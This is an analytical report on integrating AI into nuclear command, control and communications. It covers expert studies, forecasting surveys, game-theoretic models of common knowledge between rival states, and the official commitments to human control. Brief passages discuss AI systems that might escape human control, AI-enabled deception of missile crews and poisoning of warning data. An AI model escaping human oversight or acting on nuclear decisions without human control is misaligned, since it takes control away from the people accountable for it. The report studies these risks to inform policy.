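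There is no public evidence that fabricated media led either government to order an attack. The fighting escalated mainly through real strikes and ended in a ceasefire on 10 May. But both governments' assessments remain secret, so outsiders can't say whether a fake reached the people in charge of nuclear weapons.

Rumours also spread that India had hit a Pakistani nuclear site and caused a radiation leak. The International Atomic Energy Agency said there had been no leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan, but only after the ceasefire. At about the same time, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised his country's air force in a speech to the Senate, quoting what turned out to be a fake front page of a British newspaper.

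## What experts agree and disagree on

Public documents reveal little about AI in nuclear command, so several organisations have asked people who have run, built or studied these systems. Their answers show which uses of AI worry almost all of them and which they disagree about. The answers are weaker evidence of who is right, because no nuclear crisis has tested the predictions.

### Thirty-two interviews

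Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes (*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, 2025). The interviewees included a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, several nuclear scholars and the writer Cory Doctorow.

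The study mainly argues that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, because new technologies can corrupt the information that person relies on. Several interviewees feared "good decisions based on bad information". An enemy might send a president a forged video of a trusted adviser, or spread false reports that make him doubt his forces' loyalty. One interviewee worried that a president who received a polished briefing written by a language model might assume his staff had thought hard about it.

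Interviewees also worried about attacks on the people who operate nuclear forces. An enemy could identify missile crews from the traces left by their phones, apps and purchases, then use AI to write a different deceptive or threatening message to each person. One interviewee imagined a campaign, prepared over years, that would cut a state's ability to retaliate by 10% or more. As an example of how such traces can be used, Shaw and colleagues cite a Ukrainian strike that killed 89 Russian soldiers on New Year's Day 2023. Russia said the soldiers' phones had given away their position. Locating a barracks is much easier, however, than disabling a tenth of a nuclear force.

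The interviews do not independently test the argument about human control, because NTI's advisers had raised it beforehand and Shaw and colleagues set out to find dangers that keeping a human in the loop would not address. They also asked explicitly for both risks and opportunities, so it is unsurprising that they found three of each. They call the result a range of views, not a consensus, and rarely say how many interviewees held each view. The argument about human control is still a good one, and Shanahan reached much the same conclusion from his own experience.

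### Which uses of AI look safe

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs, held two meetings in Washington on AI and nuclear weapons. About 30 people attended a workshop in February 2025, which the federation described in *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). More than 60 attended a roundtable a year later, which it described in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Both groups included officials, academics and think-tank staff.

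Jon Wolfsthal, who then ran the federation's work on global risks, said before the first workshop that experts' opinions on AI in nuclear command tend to follow their older, almost "theological" views about nuclear weapons. He had found that they agree more when discussing specific uses. The workshop's participants concluded that AI is most useful where the stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exist and people can check the output. Advising a president during a missile attack meets none of these conditions.

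Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, wrote a background paper for the second meeting. He and the workshop's participants agreed about the safest and most dangerous uses but disagreed about some of those in between.

| Use of AI | Workshop, 2025 | Long, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Low risk | Low risk |
| Early warning | Low risk with rule-based software, higher with generative AI | Useful, with a modest added risk of false alarms |
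| War planning and targeting | Higher risk | Mostly lower risk |
| Advice to leaders | Higher risk | Riskier as software moves from looking up facts to recommending actions |
| Launch decisions without people | Broad concern | Extreme risk |

On planning, Long pointed out that American analysts already use machine learning to sort the satellite images used in much military targeting. He thought this had not led to risky results so far and might prevent mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The strike on the school in Minab, less than three weeks after the roundtable, shows that using AI to sort images does not guarantee that planners will catch an outdated record.

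Calling early warning a low-stakes use is odd, since ordinary software and electronics caused the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Long thinks AI would add only modestly to this danger, which is plausible, but he gives no figures. He also suggests that AI could combine sensor readings with intelligence about an enemy's readiness. A president could then count the same intelligence twice, once in his own belief that an attack is likely and again in the confidence level the software assigns to the alarm.

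### Where the disagreements lie

Experts differ on whether the main danger lies inside nuclear command or outside it. The 2025 workshop focused on tools that help leaders make nuclear decisions, while NTI's interviewees talked mostly about the technology and information surrounding nuclear forces. Much of this difference comes from what the organisers asked. The workshop was about nuclear command systems, and the NTI study deliberately excluded how AI might come to control nuclear weapons. Neither group compared the two dangers directly.

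For now, the public record suggests that the greater risk comes from AI outside nuclear command systems, because armed forces are adopting it much faster in intelligence and conventional operations. Participants in the workshop noted that much of the American nuclear command system is too old to run modern AI. The protection this provides will weaken as the United States modernises the system.

The second dispute is whether language models create new risks or increase existing ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) draws on six roundtables about AI and global dangers, attended by more than 300 people. It concludes that military AI mainly changes the conditions in which familiar kinds of escalation unfold, above all by leaving less time to decide. NTI's study instead describes "new pathways" to nuclear use. The two views are closer than they sound. Forged messages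 are old, for example, but language models could let an enemy write a different one for every member of a missile force, which was not possible before.

Experts disagree more deeply about future AI. *Converging Risks* describes three camps: people who think AI is overhyped, people who think it is powerful but will spread and be managed like earlier technologies, and people who expect increasingly autonomous systems that may escape human control. If the third camp is right, AI could become an actor that governments may be unable to deter or bargain with, a danger with no real precedent in nuclear strategy. Experts may therefore disagree about nuclear risk because they disagree about what AI will be able to do.

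Experts also disagree on whether AI could lower nuclear risk on balance. Participants in the 2026 roundtable reached no common view. At the earlier workshop, some participants hoped that AI would give leaders more time, while others feared that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions. Participants also pointed out that governments can gain time without AI, for instance by changing doctrine, and said they knew of no official American method for comparing the options. A fair test of an AI warning tool would compare it with both the existing equipment and a decision to rely less on launch on warning.

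### Different meanings and missing knowledge

Nuclear and AI specialists do not always mean the same thing by "AI". In one publication, the Federation of American Scientists counts rule-based programs as "classic AI" when describing what the United States already uses for early warning, but a background paper in the same publication says that in nuclear command, AI generally means systems that learn from data, not rule-based ones. Whether AI has been part of missile warning for decades or is only now arriving depends on the definition. The term "meaningful human control" is also unclear. Workshop participants noted that even the governments that had promised to keep people in charge had not agreed on what that required.

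Participants in the 2026 roundtable described a "translation problem" between the two fields. Policymakers often know too little about what current models can and can't do to write precise rules, while AI developers often know too little about nuclear operations and crises to foresee how their products might behave in them. Testing is hard for both groups because a model can be excellent at one task and unexpectedly poor at a similar one. Several participants therefore wanted models and their users to be tested together.

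Each field also borrows misleading comparisons from the other. Policymakers in Washington often call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, but the US government controlled the development of the bomb, while private companies build the leading AI models. Some people compare the computing power used to train AI with the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. This comparison is weak, as Ankit Panda explains in the other background paper for the roundtable. Physics largely determines how much of these materials a bomb needs, so inspectors know what quantity matters. No similar threshold separates safe from dangerous amounts of computing power, because data and training methods matter too.

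AI specialists have also borrowed from nuclear deterrence. *From nuclear stability to AI safety* (Jones, 2025) discusses Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal in which the threat of sabotage would discourage states from seeking dominance in AI. Jones considers the analogy provocative and wants nuclear specialists to teach AI companies more about nuclear risk.

Some widely shared beliefs may be wrong or too simple. In a background paper for the 2025 workshop, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued that people would be unlikely to contradict an AI system that reported a nuclear launch. He may be right, but neither the officers' response to the American false alarms nor the results of *Black Box Warfare* supports his argument. *Converging Risks* repeats the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear catastrophe, which goes beyond the evidence.

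Classification makes such errors harder to correct. The 2025 workshop was unclassified, so anyone there who knew the details of current warning software could not have described them. The US government has completed a technical review of the safety and reliability of its nuclear weapons and related systems, but the review is classified. AI companies also keep secrets, and *Converging Risks* urges the government to build enough expertise to judge the companies' claims independently. Very few people have access to both classified nuclear information and AI companies' secrets, and the training to understand them.

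The gap is even wider between rival states. According to participants in the 2025 workshop, China and the United States each assume the other is pursuing nuclear uses of AI that could harm them. Each may also assume the worst about the other's automation. The participants discussed China with the help of two academic specialists, which is a reasonable way to learn about Chinese thinking but can't show how Chinese officials would answer the same questions.

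### Overlapping groups and funders

Agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because some of the same people contributed to several of them. NTI interviewed James Acton and Tong Zhao, both of the Carnegie Endowment, who also contributed to the Federation of American Scientists' project. Both also advised on the largest survey of nuclear forecasts, as did Wolfsthal.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the federation's meetings and all three of its publications. One of NTI's funders, the investor Ray Rothrock, was also an interviewee. These ties don't mean that funders dictated the findings, and Long's fairly relaxed paper is evidence that the federation's organisers invited other views. But people who accept an invitation to discuss AI and nuclear danger probably take the subject more seriously than those who decline.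 The most convincing agreement is therefore between people who otherwise differ. For example, Long and the workshop's participants both think AI is much safer to use in maintenance than in launch decisions.

### Putting numbers on the risk

Disagreement among experts is easier to see when they give numerical forecasts. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The typical participant spent nine hours on two surveys.

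The table compares the results with those of earlier surveys that Williams and colleagues collected. The yearly figures in the last three rows are calculated from the survey's publication in October 2024.

| Year and group | Event | Median forecast | Rough chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997: 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2005: 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
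| 2022: 12 experts on catastrophic risks | Nuclear weapons cut the human population by 10% by 2100 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 2022: 88 superforecasters | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2024: 110 nuclear experts | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 2024: 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2024: sample of the US public | The same | 10% | 0.5% |

The events in the table differ too much to show whether nuclear risk has risen or fallen. In the 2024 survey, however, everyone forecast the same event, and the public's median was ten times the superforecasters'. In a 2025 pilot study, Acton and colleagues treat such disagreement as useful in itself because it gives some sense of how uncertain the forecasts are.

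Discussion may not remove the disagreement. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave specialists and superforecasters four months to argue about threats to humanity, and offered them rewards for presenting their best arguments. Specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither side changed its views much. The specialists may be more pessimistic because they know something the superforecasters don't, or because people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying it.

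None of the medians in the table isolates AI's contribution, but the 2024 survey suggests how researchers could estimate it. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and thought an invasion would raise the risk of nuclear catastrophe from 5% to about 10%. For the overall risk to be 5%, the risk without an invasion would have to be about 3.3%, so the possibility of an invasion would account for about a third of the total. This is only a rough illustration, because medians of many people's answers aren't always consistent with each other.

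Forecasters could answer the same two questions about a specific use of AI, such as software that advises a president during an attack. A single figure for AI's share could hide large effects that cancel out, such as better missile warning and worse intelligence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), a project with the forecasting platform Metaculus, deals with AI and nuclear weapons together.

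One question in the 2024 survey relates indirectly to AI. The median respondent did not think that easier detection of missile submarines would change the risk of catastrophe. That fits Glaser's argument that only a few weapons need to survive, although a minority of respondents may have expected a large change. The survey had very few participants from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, so it provides little evidence of how specialists in China or Russia would see a threat to their own submarines.

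Respondents were more hopeful about better communication between leaders in a crisis. They ranked it above ending the US president's sole authority to order a launch, according to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which summarises an article on this forecasting work.

Nobody can yet say which group forecasts nuclear catastrophe best. The experts surveyed in 2005 put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%. None occurred, but that doesn't show they were wrong, since an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five. If no catastrophe has happened by 2045, someone who began undecided between the 5% and 1% forecasts should still be only about 51% confident that the 1% forecast was better. The forecasts about Taiwan can be checked in 2030 and will help show who is good at predicting how a crisis begins, though that may be a different skill from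 predicting whether it turns nuclear.

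## What common knowledge is and why private knowledge may not be enough

Specialists in one field or country often lack facts that others have. One remedy is common knowledge in the everyday sense, a body of facts that experts and officials share. Philosophers and game theorists use a stricter definition, in which a fact is common knowledge only if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

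Writers on AI and nuclear weapons mostly have the everyday sense of "common knowledge" in mind. The Federation of American Scientists found that participants in its 2025 workshop broadly agreed on some basic facts, including that parts of nuclear command already use AI, mainly for early warning and signals processing. Governments agree on less. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that they lack a shared understanding even of "human control".

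Sharing facts can help even if nobody knows who else has them. A government that learns of a flaw in its warning software can fix it, whatever its rival knows. But whether a government can safely keep AI out of part of its command system depends on what its rival will do, which depends on what the rival expects the government to do. Common knowledge in the strict sense matters for decisions like this. The theory of common knowledge comes from philosophy and economics, so applying it to nuclear command is an argument by analogy.

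### An endless chain

Let E be a fact, and let K(E) mean that everyone in a group knows E. Then K(K(E)) means that everyone knows that everyone knows E. E is common knowledge if K(E), K(K(E)), K(K(K(E))) and every longer statement of this form are true.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) shows why it can matter to say aloud what everyone already knows. Several people are eating spare ribs, and two of them have sauce on their faces. Each person can see everyone else's face but not their own, so they all know that at least one person is messy. The cook announces this anyway, and says he will keep ringing a bell until every messy person has wiped their face.

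Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner sees only one messy face, and reasons that its owner would have wiped it if everyone else had looked clean. Her own face must therefore be messy too, so both messy diners reach for a napkin at the second ring. Without the announcement, they would have learned nothing from each other's failure to move.

Nobody can think through an endless chain, but the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1969 that a public event can generate the whole chain if it meets three conditions:

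- Everyone has reason to believe that the event happened.
- The event gives everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe it happened.
- The event gives everyone reason to believe E.

People must also share enough background information and standards of reasoning to count on each other to draw the same conclusion. Under the formal definition the mathematician Robert Aumann gave in 1976, a fact is common knowledge in a group if something has happened that guarantees the fact and that nobody in the group could have failed to notice. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" "unfortunate", because what people believe in common may be false.

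### Two states that both want restraint

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to restrain their use of AI in nuclear command or to automate more of it so they can respond faster. The numbers in this table are invented, and higher numbers mean better outcomes.

| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A automates | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

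Each state does best, with a payoff of 4, if both restrain. A state that automates while its rival restrains gets 3. But a state that restrains alone gets the worst result, because it faces a faster opponent.

Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will restrain. On average, A gets 4p from restraining and 3p + 2(1 − p) from automating, so restraining is better only if p is above two-thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will too.

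Both states can want restraint and still automate. Suppose A is 90% sure from its spies that B wants to restrain, but thinks there is only a 60% chance that B has learned the same about A. If B hasn't, it will automate to protect itself. If the two estimates are independent, A can give B at most a 54% chance of restraining. At 54%, A expects 2.16 from restraining and 2.54 from automating, so it automates. If B reasons the same way, each gets 2 instead of the 4 it could have had, even though each was right that the other wanted restraint.

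Even common knowledge that both sides would prefer neither to automate may not be enough to prevent automation. If each side expects the other to automate, its best response is to automate too. Each also needs to expect the other to hold back.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested a game with the same two-thirds threshold on volunteers in Barcelona, most of them students, who played for small sums. He had the instructions read aloud so that everyone knew everyone had heard the rules. Even so, both players cooperated in only 21% of games. When one player could first send a written note saying what they intended to do, both cooperated in 101 of 120 games, or 84%. The note was not binding, and it added no information about the rules.

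### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that even a long series of confirmations can leave two players no better coordinated than if they had never communicated. His game resembles an older puzzle about two generals who must attack together but can communicate only through messengers, any of whom the enemy might capture.

The same thing can happen to the two states. Suppose there is a 10% chance that A is determined to automate whatever B does, and only A knows whether it is. If A is willing to show restraint, its computer sends a message to tell B. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and if one is lost, the exchange stops.

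1. If B receives no message, it concludes that A is about 92% likely to be determined to automate, so B automates.
2. If A sends its message and gets no confirmation, either the message or the confirmation went missing. The chance that it was the message is just over 50%, and in that case B will automate. A therefore puts the chance that B will restrain below 50%, well short of two-thirds, so A automates.
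3. If B receives the message but gets no answer to its confirmation, it is in the same position. The chance that A never received the confirmation is just over 50%, and in that case A will automate. So B automates.
4. The same reasoning applies to every later confirmation.

If A is willing to restrain, the computers will send about 100 messages on average before one goes missing, and both states will still automate. They could have done better with no messages, because B would have thought A 90% likely to be willing, A would have known this, and both could have restrained. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives a similar example in which extra information destroys two people's shared confidence.

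Real governments would not reason through a hundred steps, and Rubinstein noted that his result clashes with what people would expect. The philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that people can coordinate after a few messages because they don't assume everyone is perfectly rational.

The result also depends on how much a state fears restraining alone. If secure submarines raised the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1.5, the threshold would fall from two-thirds to one-third. A could then restrain without waiting for confirmation, even though it was only about 50% sure its message had arrived.

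### High confidence instead of certainty

A single message with no reply works much better. A is 99% sure that the message will arrive. If it does, B knows that A is willing and how sure A is that B received the message. Both can then show restraint, and if A is willing, they fail to coordinate only in the 1% of cases where the message is lost. They still lack common knowledge, because A can't be certain that the message arrived.

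When the message arrives, the two sides have common p-belief, an idea Monderer and Samet (1989) introduced in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. A fact is common p-belief if both sides believe it with a probability of at least p, both believe with at least that probability that both believe it, and so on. Here p is 99%. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) explains that if players could coordinate with common knowledge of the game, they can come close to doing so with common p-belief, provided that p is near enough to 1. Philosophers dispute whether anyone ever has common knowledge in the strict sense, but rivals don't need to settle that question if they can reach high shared confidence.

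High confidence works less well when there are many possible agreements. Morris and Shin describe a game in which players choose from a continuous range of actions, and the best action depends on circumstances. With common knowledge of the circumstances, the players could always choose the best action together. With common p-belief, however close p is to 1, the only stable outcome is for everyone to take the same action in all circumstances. This suggests that governments would find it easier to rely on a fixed rule, such as requiring a person to give every launch order, than on one that allowed more automation as the threat grew.

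### What makes a fact public

The simplest way to make a fact public is to announce it. Messmer suggests that if nuclear-armed states can't agree on a joint statement, their leaders could each declare that they do not intend to use AI in launch decisions. A joint statement would give them a firmer shared understanding, because negotiators would have to find out whether they meant the same thing by it.

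Joint exercises can reveal more than statements do. If officers from two countries worked through a simulated false alarm together, each group would see how the other checked a warning and know that the other was watching too.

Governments also learn from each other's behaviour. A government can use satellites to check whether a rival's bombers have returned to their usual bases, and the rival knows this. But satellite images cannot show whether software has stopped recommending targets, so observation is a weaker basis for trusting a rival's restraint with AI than its restraint with aircraft or missiles.

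Private talks between pairs of governments may not produce common knowledge among a larger group. Michael Chwe modelled four people who would each join a revolt only if at least three of them took part. In one version, the four form a square and each talks only to the two neighbours. All four are willing, and each knows that both neighbours are, so everyone knows that enough people are willing. Yet nobody acts, because nobody knows that the others know this. If three of them all talk to each other, those three revolt. Four nuclear-armed states that each held talks with only two of the others could fail to show restraint for the same reason.

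The knowledge also has to reach the right people within each state. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch apparently never reached the Russian radar crews. An agreement about AI that only diplomats understood would be little help to an officer assessing a warning.

Two governments may also draw different conclusions from the same event. Zatsepina (2026), who studies Russia, argues that nuclear powers understand deterrence differently, and that this could increase the risk of misperception as AI enters their decision-making. These differences would weaken the shared background that Lewis thought common knowledge required. For example, one government might announce a backup launch system to show that it doesn't need to strike first, but its rival might see the announcement as a threat.

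### What both sides would need to know

Rivals would need to understand how each other's AI can fail. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025), some risks are inherent in machine learning, so every state that uses it faces them. Governments could discuss these general weaknesses without describing any particular system. An essay in *War on the Rocks* proposes estimating the chance that a given combination of AI and other systems would cause an accidental launch, and keeping that chance below an acceptable level. Knowing that a rival had set such a limit would be useful, but the estimate would be doubtful. The essay acknowledges that much of the discussion is speculative because AI models are poorly understood and nuclear systems are complex and opaque.

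They would also need to know where AI is and isn't used. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear command means little unless states agree on what counts as nuclear command. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3 systems, and that many other networks and sensors feed into them or could. The boundary is even less clear in some other states. The European Leadership Network (2025) adds that each state builds its command system around its own doctrine and capabilities, so one list of permitted uses might not fit them all. States may find it easier to agree on functions, such as choosing targets or sending launch orders, than on named systems.

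Third, states need a way to recognise an act that a machine caused. A false AI finding led US forces to prepare to intercept a Chinese ship. If they had gone ahead, China would have had little reason to suspect a software error. But a government could blame software for something it had done on purpose. A claim of software error would be more believable if the government also did things that a deliberate attacker would avoid, such as recalling nearby forces at once or letting the other side examine the data behind the decision.

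Finally, each side would need to know what the other means by human control. A government could say that Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode is under human control because a president would have chosen the responses in advance. It could say the same of Perimeter because officers in a bunker reportedly make the final decision. A rival might take the phrase to mean that a leader would review the evidence during the attack.

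### The case against disclosure

Openness about weaknesses can invite attack. If a state revealed which images fool its warning software, an enemy could copy them. Even a general warning that some data may be false may lead officers to doubt data that are true. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024) describes a "liar's dividend" for attackers who poison the data that algorithms use, which may leave decision-makers paralysed or lead to inadvertent escalation.

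This is a good reason to keep technical details secret, but a weaker reason to hide safeguards. A government could reveal that no launch order can rest on one program's output without saying what the program looks for or how to deceive it. Some weaknesses are inherent in machine learning, so a capable rival will already know about them, but it may not know whether the other government has noticed them too.

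Ambiguity can also deter. An enemy that isn't sure whether attacking the leadership would set off automatic retaliation may decide not to risk it. A state with a small arsenal might be especially unwilling to give up that ambiguity.

But deterrence also requires the enemy to believe it will be safe if it holds back. If it thinks a machine might launch on a false alarm, it has less reason to hold back. A government can stay vague about what would make it use nuclear weapons and still be clear that a person would decide. The Estonia experiments don't support ambiguity about automation either, because participants knew the automated system was on.

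A more serious problem is that governments may be unable to check each other's promises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that nobody has a method for verifying whether an advanced model will make catastrophically escalatory decisions. A state that promises its software is safe could be sincere but wrong, or it could be lying. In the assurance game, A gains if B restrains, whatever A plans to do. Aumann argued that a promise to cooperate in games like this therefore conveys no information, because a player who meant to break it would make the same promise.

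The Barcelona experiment tested this argument, and the players' success with notes counts against it. A player who expects the other to believe a promise does best by keeping it. But when Charness had senders choose their action before writing the note, messages made much less difference, and the results were closer to what Aumann had predicted. A government that has already built an automated system and is now deciding what to say about it may be more like these senders.

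Charness describes another less encouraging result, from an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which both players sent messages. Players promised to cooperate 81% of the time but did so only 42% of the time, though this was still better than the 19% without messages. The evidence supports making promises before the systems are built, and about things that others can check. For example, inspectors could watch a test of whether a launch procedure works without a person, even if they couldn't predict everything a model might do.

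Common knowledge can't produce cooperation where interests conflict. Suppose a state gets 3 if both it and its rival hold back from automating, but 5 if it automates while its rival holds back. In this prisoner's dilemma, automating is better whatever the rival does, so both automate, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. When Charness's players played a game of this kind, senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 games, but both players cooperated in only 2.

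Knowing more about each other could make rivals more afraid, for example if each learns that the other would gain from striking first. But rivals with opposing interests in a war can still share an interest in not starting one by mistake. They may be playing an assurance game over false alarms and a prisoner's dilemma over the speed of conventional operations, so talks about false alarms are more likely to succeed than talks about speed.

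However, governments may see their interests differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that every nuclear power would keep to a ban on automated launch decisions, and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Reassurance alone would probably not persuade such a state to show restraint. It might first need forces it trusted to survive an attack, so that restraint looked less dangerous.

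## What governments have said and agreed about AI and nuclear weapons

In November 2024, the leaders of China and the United States agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments announced the agreement, so each could be sure that the other knew about the commitment. The commitment's requirements were less clear, as is true of most official texts on AI and nuclear weapons.

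| Text | What people are meant to control | Who accepted it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, July 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | France, the United Kingdom, the United States | Joint statement of policy |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | The same | About 60 governments, including France, Pakistan, the UK and the US | Not binding |
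| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | China, the US | Matching statements after a meeting |
| US defence act, December 2024 | The carrying out of a president's decision on nuclear use | The US | Statement of policy in law |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed | Not binding |
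| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | "Major military actions" | China and the US, according to the US Treasury secretary | Known from an official's interview |

None of these texts gives one state a way to check what another is doing.

### Promises made from 2022 to 2024

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the first joint commitment in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (these three, China and Russia), and its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The three governments said they would keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. This covers the launch decision and also steps that inform it, such as a warning assessment or a president's briefing, but each government decides for itself which actions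 are critical.

The United States then tried to get other governments to adopt the same sentence. It appeared in the first version of an American declaration on military AI in February 2023, but not in the version that other states joined that November. In September 2024, about 60 governments endorsed a longer text that included the sentence at a summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI. China attended but did not endorse the text, and the hosts had not invited Russia. At the next summit in the series, in Spain in February 2026, neither China nor the United States signed the closing declaration.

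Nine weeks before leaving office, President Biden met President Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was China's first such commitment with a rival. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) recounts that China had broken off talks with the United States on nuclear risks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Officials therefore had no regular nuclear talks in which to compare what they meant by "control".

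The American commitment in law is harder for a new president to abandon. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But this is a statement of policy with no penalty, and it contains much less about how a president comes to believe that an attack is under way. A bill introduced in 2023, which Congress did not pass, would have gone further by denying federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control.

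### What "human control" covers

Suppose one program discards faint radar echoes as clutter, another ranks the president's strike options, and a third sends the launch order once the president has approved it. All three fit the Biden–Xi statement, because the president still decides. Under the 2022 wording, people would also have to control the first two programs if their work counted as critical to informing the decision. An ally and a rival could reasonably disagree about whether that work was critical.

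Governments also use different words for the human role. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI promises human *political* control of nuclear weapons at all times, which suggests control by elected leaders and not just officers. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to decisions to start or end nuclear use. The General Assembly's resolution refers to "control and oversight". Oversight is usually a weaker requirement than control, since a person who only watches a system and can stop it might be said to oversee it.

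No text in the table specifies how much time or information the person must have. The Biden–Xi statement rules out a machine that launches weapons by itself, but a leader could satisfy it by approving whatever the machine suggests. Under that statement, a leader with two minutes, one recommended option and no way to question the warning would still be in control of the decision.

These promises mostly leave open the uses of AI that interest armed forces. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, reproduces a European Leadership Network comparison showing that sources from the United States, China and Russia discuss AI for early warning, command and targeting. Some Russian sources also see a use for it in planning retaliation. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission and helped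 it interpret large streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes him and warns that the speed gained from AI could weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as well as decisions.

None of this breaks the promises in the table, except possibly the 2022 one, depending on what "critical" means. If a rival heard Strategic Command describe AI as integral to its mission, it could not tell from any of these texts whether a human analyst still checks the data before the software does.

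### Five states or seven?

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have joined other countries in a statement about human control of nuclear weapons. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have each done so with at least one other nuclear-armed state, and Pakistan endorsed the Seoul text. One count from August 2026 put the total at seven, but it must include looser national statements, because India, Israel, North Korea and Russia have joined none of the joint texts.

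Such statements are hard to count because some, like India's, cover nuclear weapons only by implication. According to ORF, India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025 that human judgement and oversight are essential in military uses of AI. Yet ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because its political leaders keep firm control over the weapons. A state that has made no explicit promise may therefore rely less on software than one that has.

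### The General Assembly vote

Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is the most detailed of these texts. Its preamble covers dangers that arise well before a launch decision, such as shorter response times, false outputs, intrusion by hackers and automation bias. The Assembly then did four things:

- It demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated.
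- It urged nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asked them to explain, voluntarily and as far as national security allows, how they put those policies into practice.
- It stressed the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures on human control.
- It put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

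In NPT language, "nuclear-weapon states" means only the five that the treaty recognises. On that reading, the request for published policies doesn't apply to India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan.

The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the text by 115 votes to 8 on 6 November 2025. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as six nuclear-armed states plus Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

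| State | Position on human control | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 paper, Seoul text, Biden–Xi statement, own law | Against |
| France | 2022 paper, Seoul text | Against |
| United Kingdom | 2022 paper, Seoul text, own policy | Against |
| Russia | None of the joint texts | Against |
| Israel | None of the joint texts | Against |
| North Korea | None of the joint texts | Against |
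| China | Biden–Xi statement | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Seoul text | Abstained |
| India | General statement on military AI | Abstained |

France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution, although they were the first to promise human control together. Their votes don't show that they now reject it. Their stated objection, according to RSIS, a research school in Singapore, was that the resolution ignored the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command. That is accurate, since the text mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as verifying that states have given up their weapons. Better warning software could also prevent false alarms, but the resolution doesn't forbid such software, so the omission is a weak reason to vote against it.

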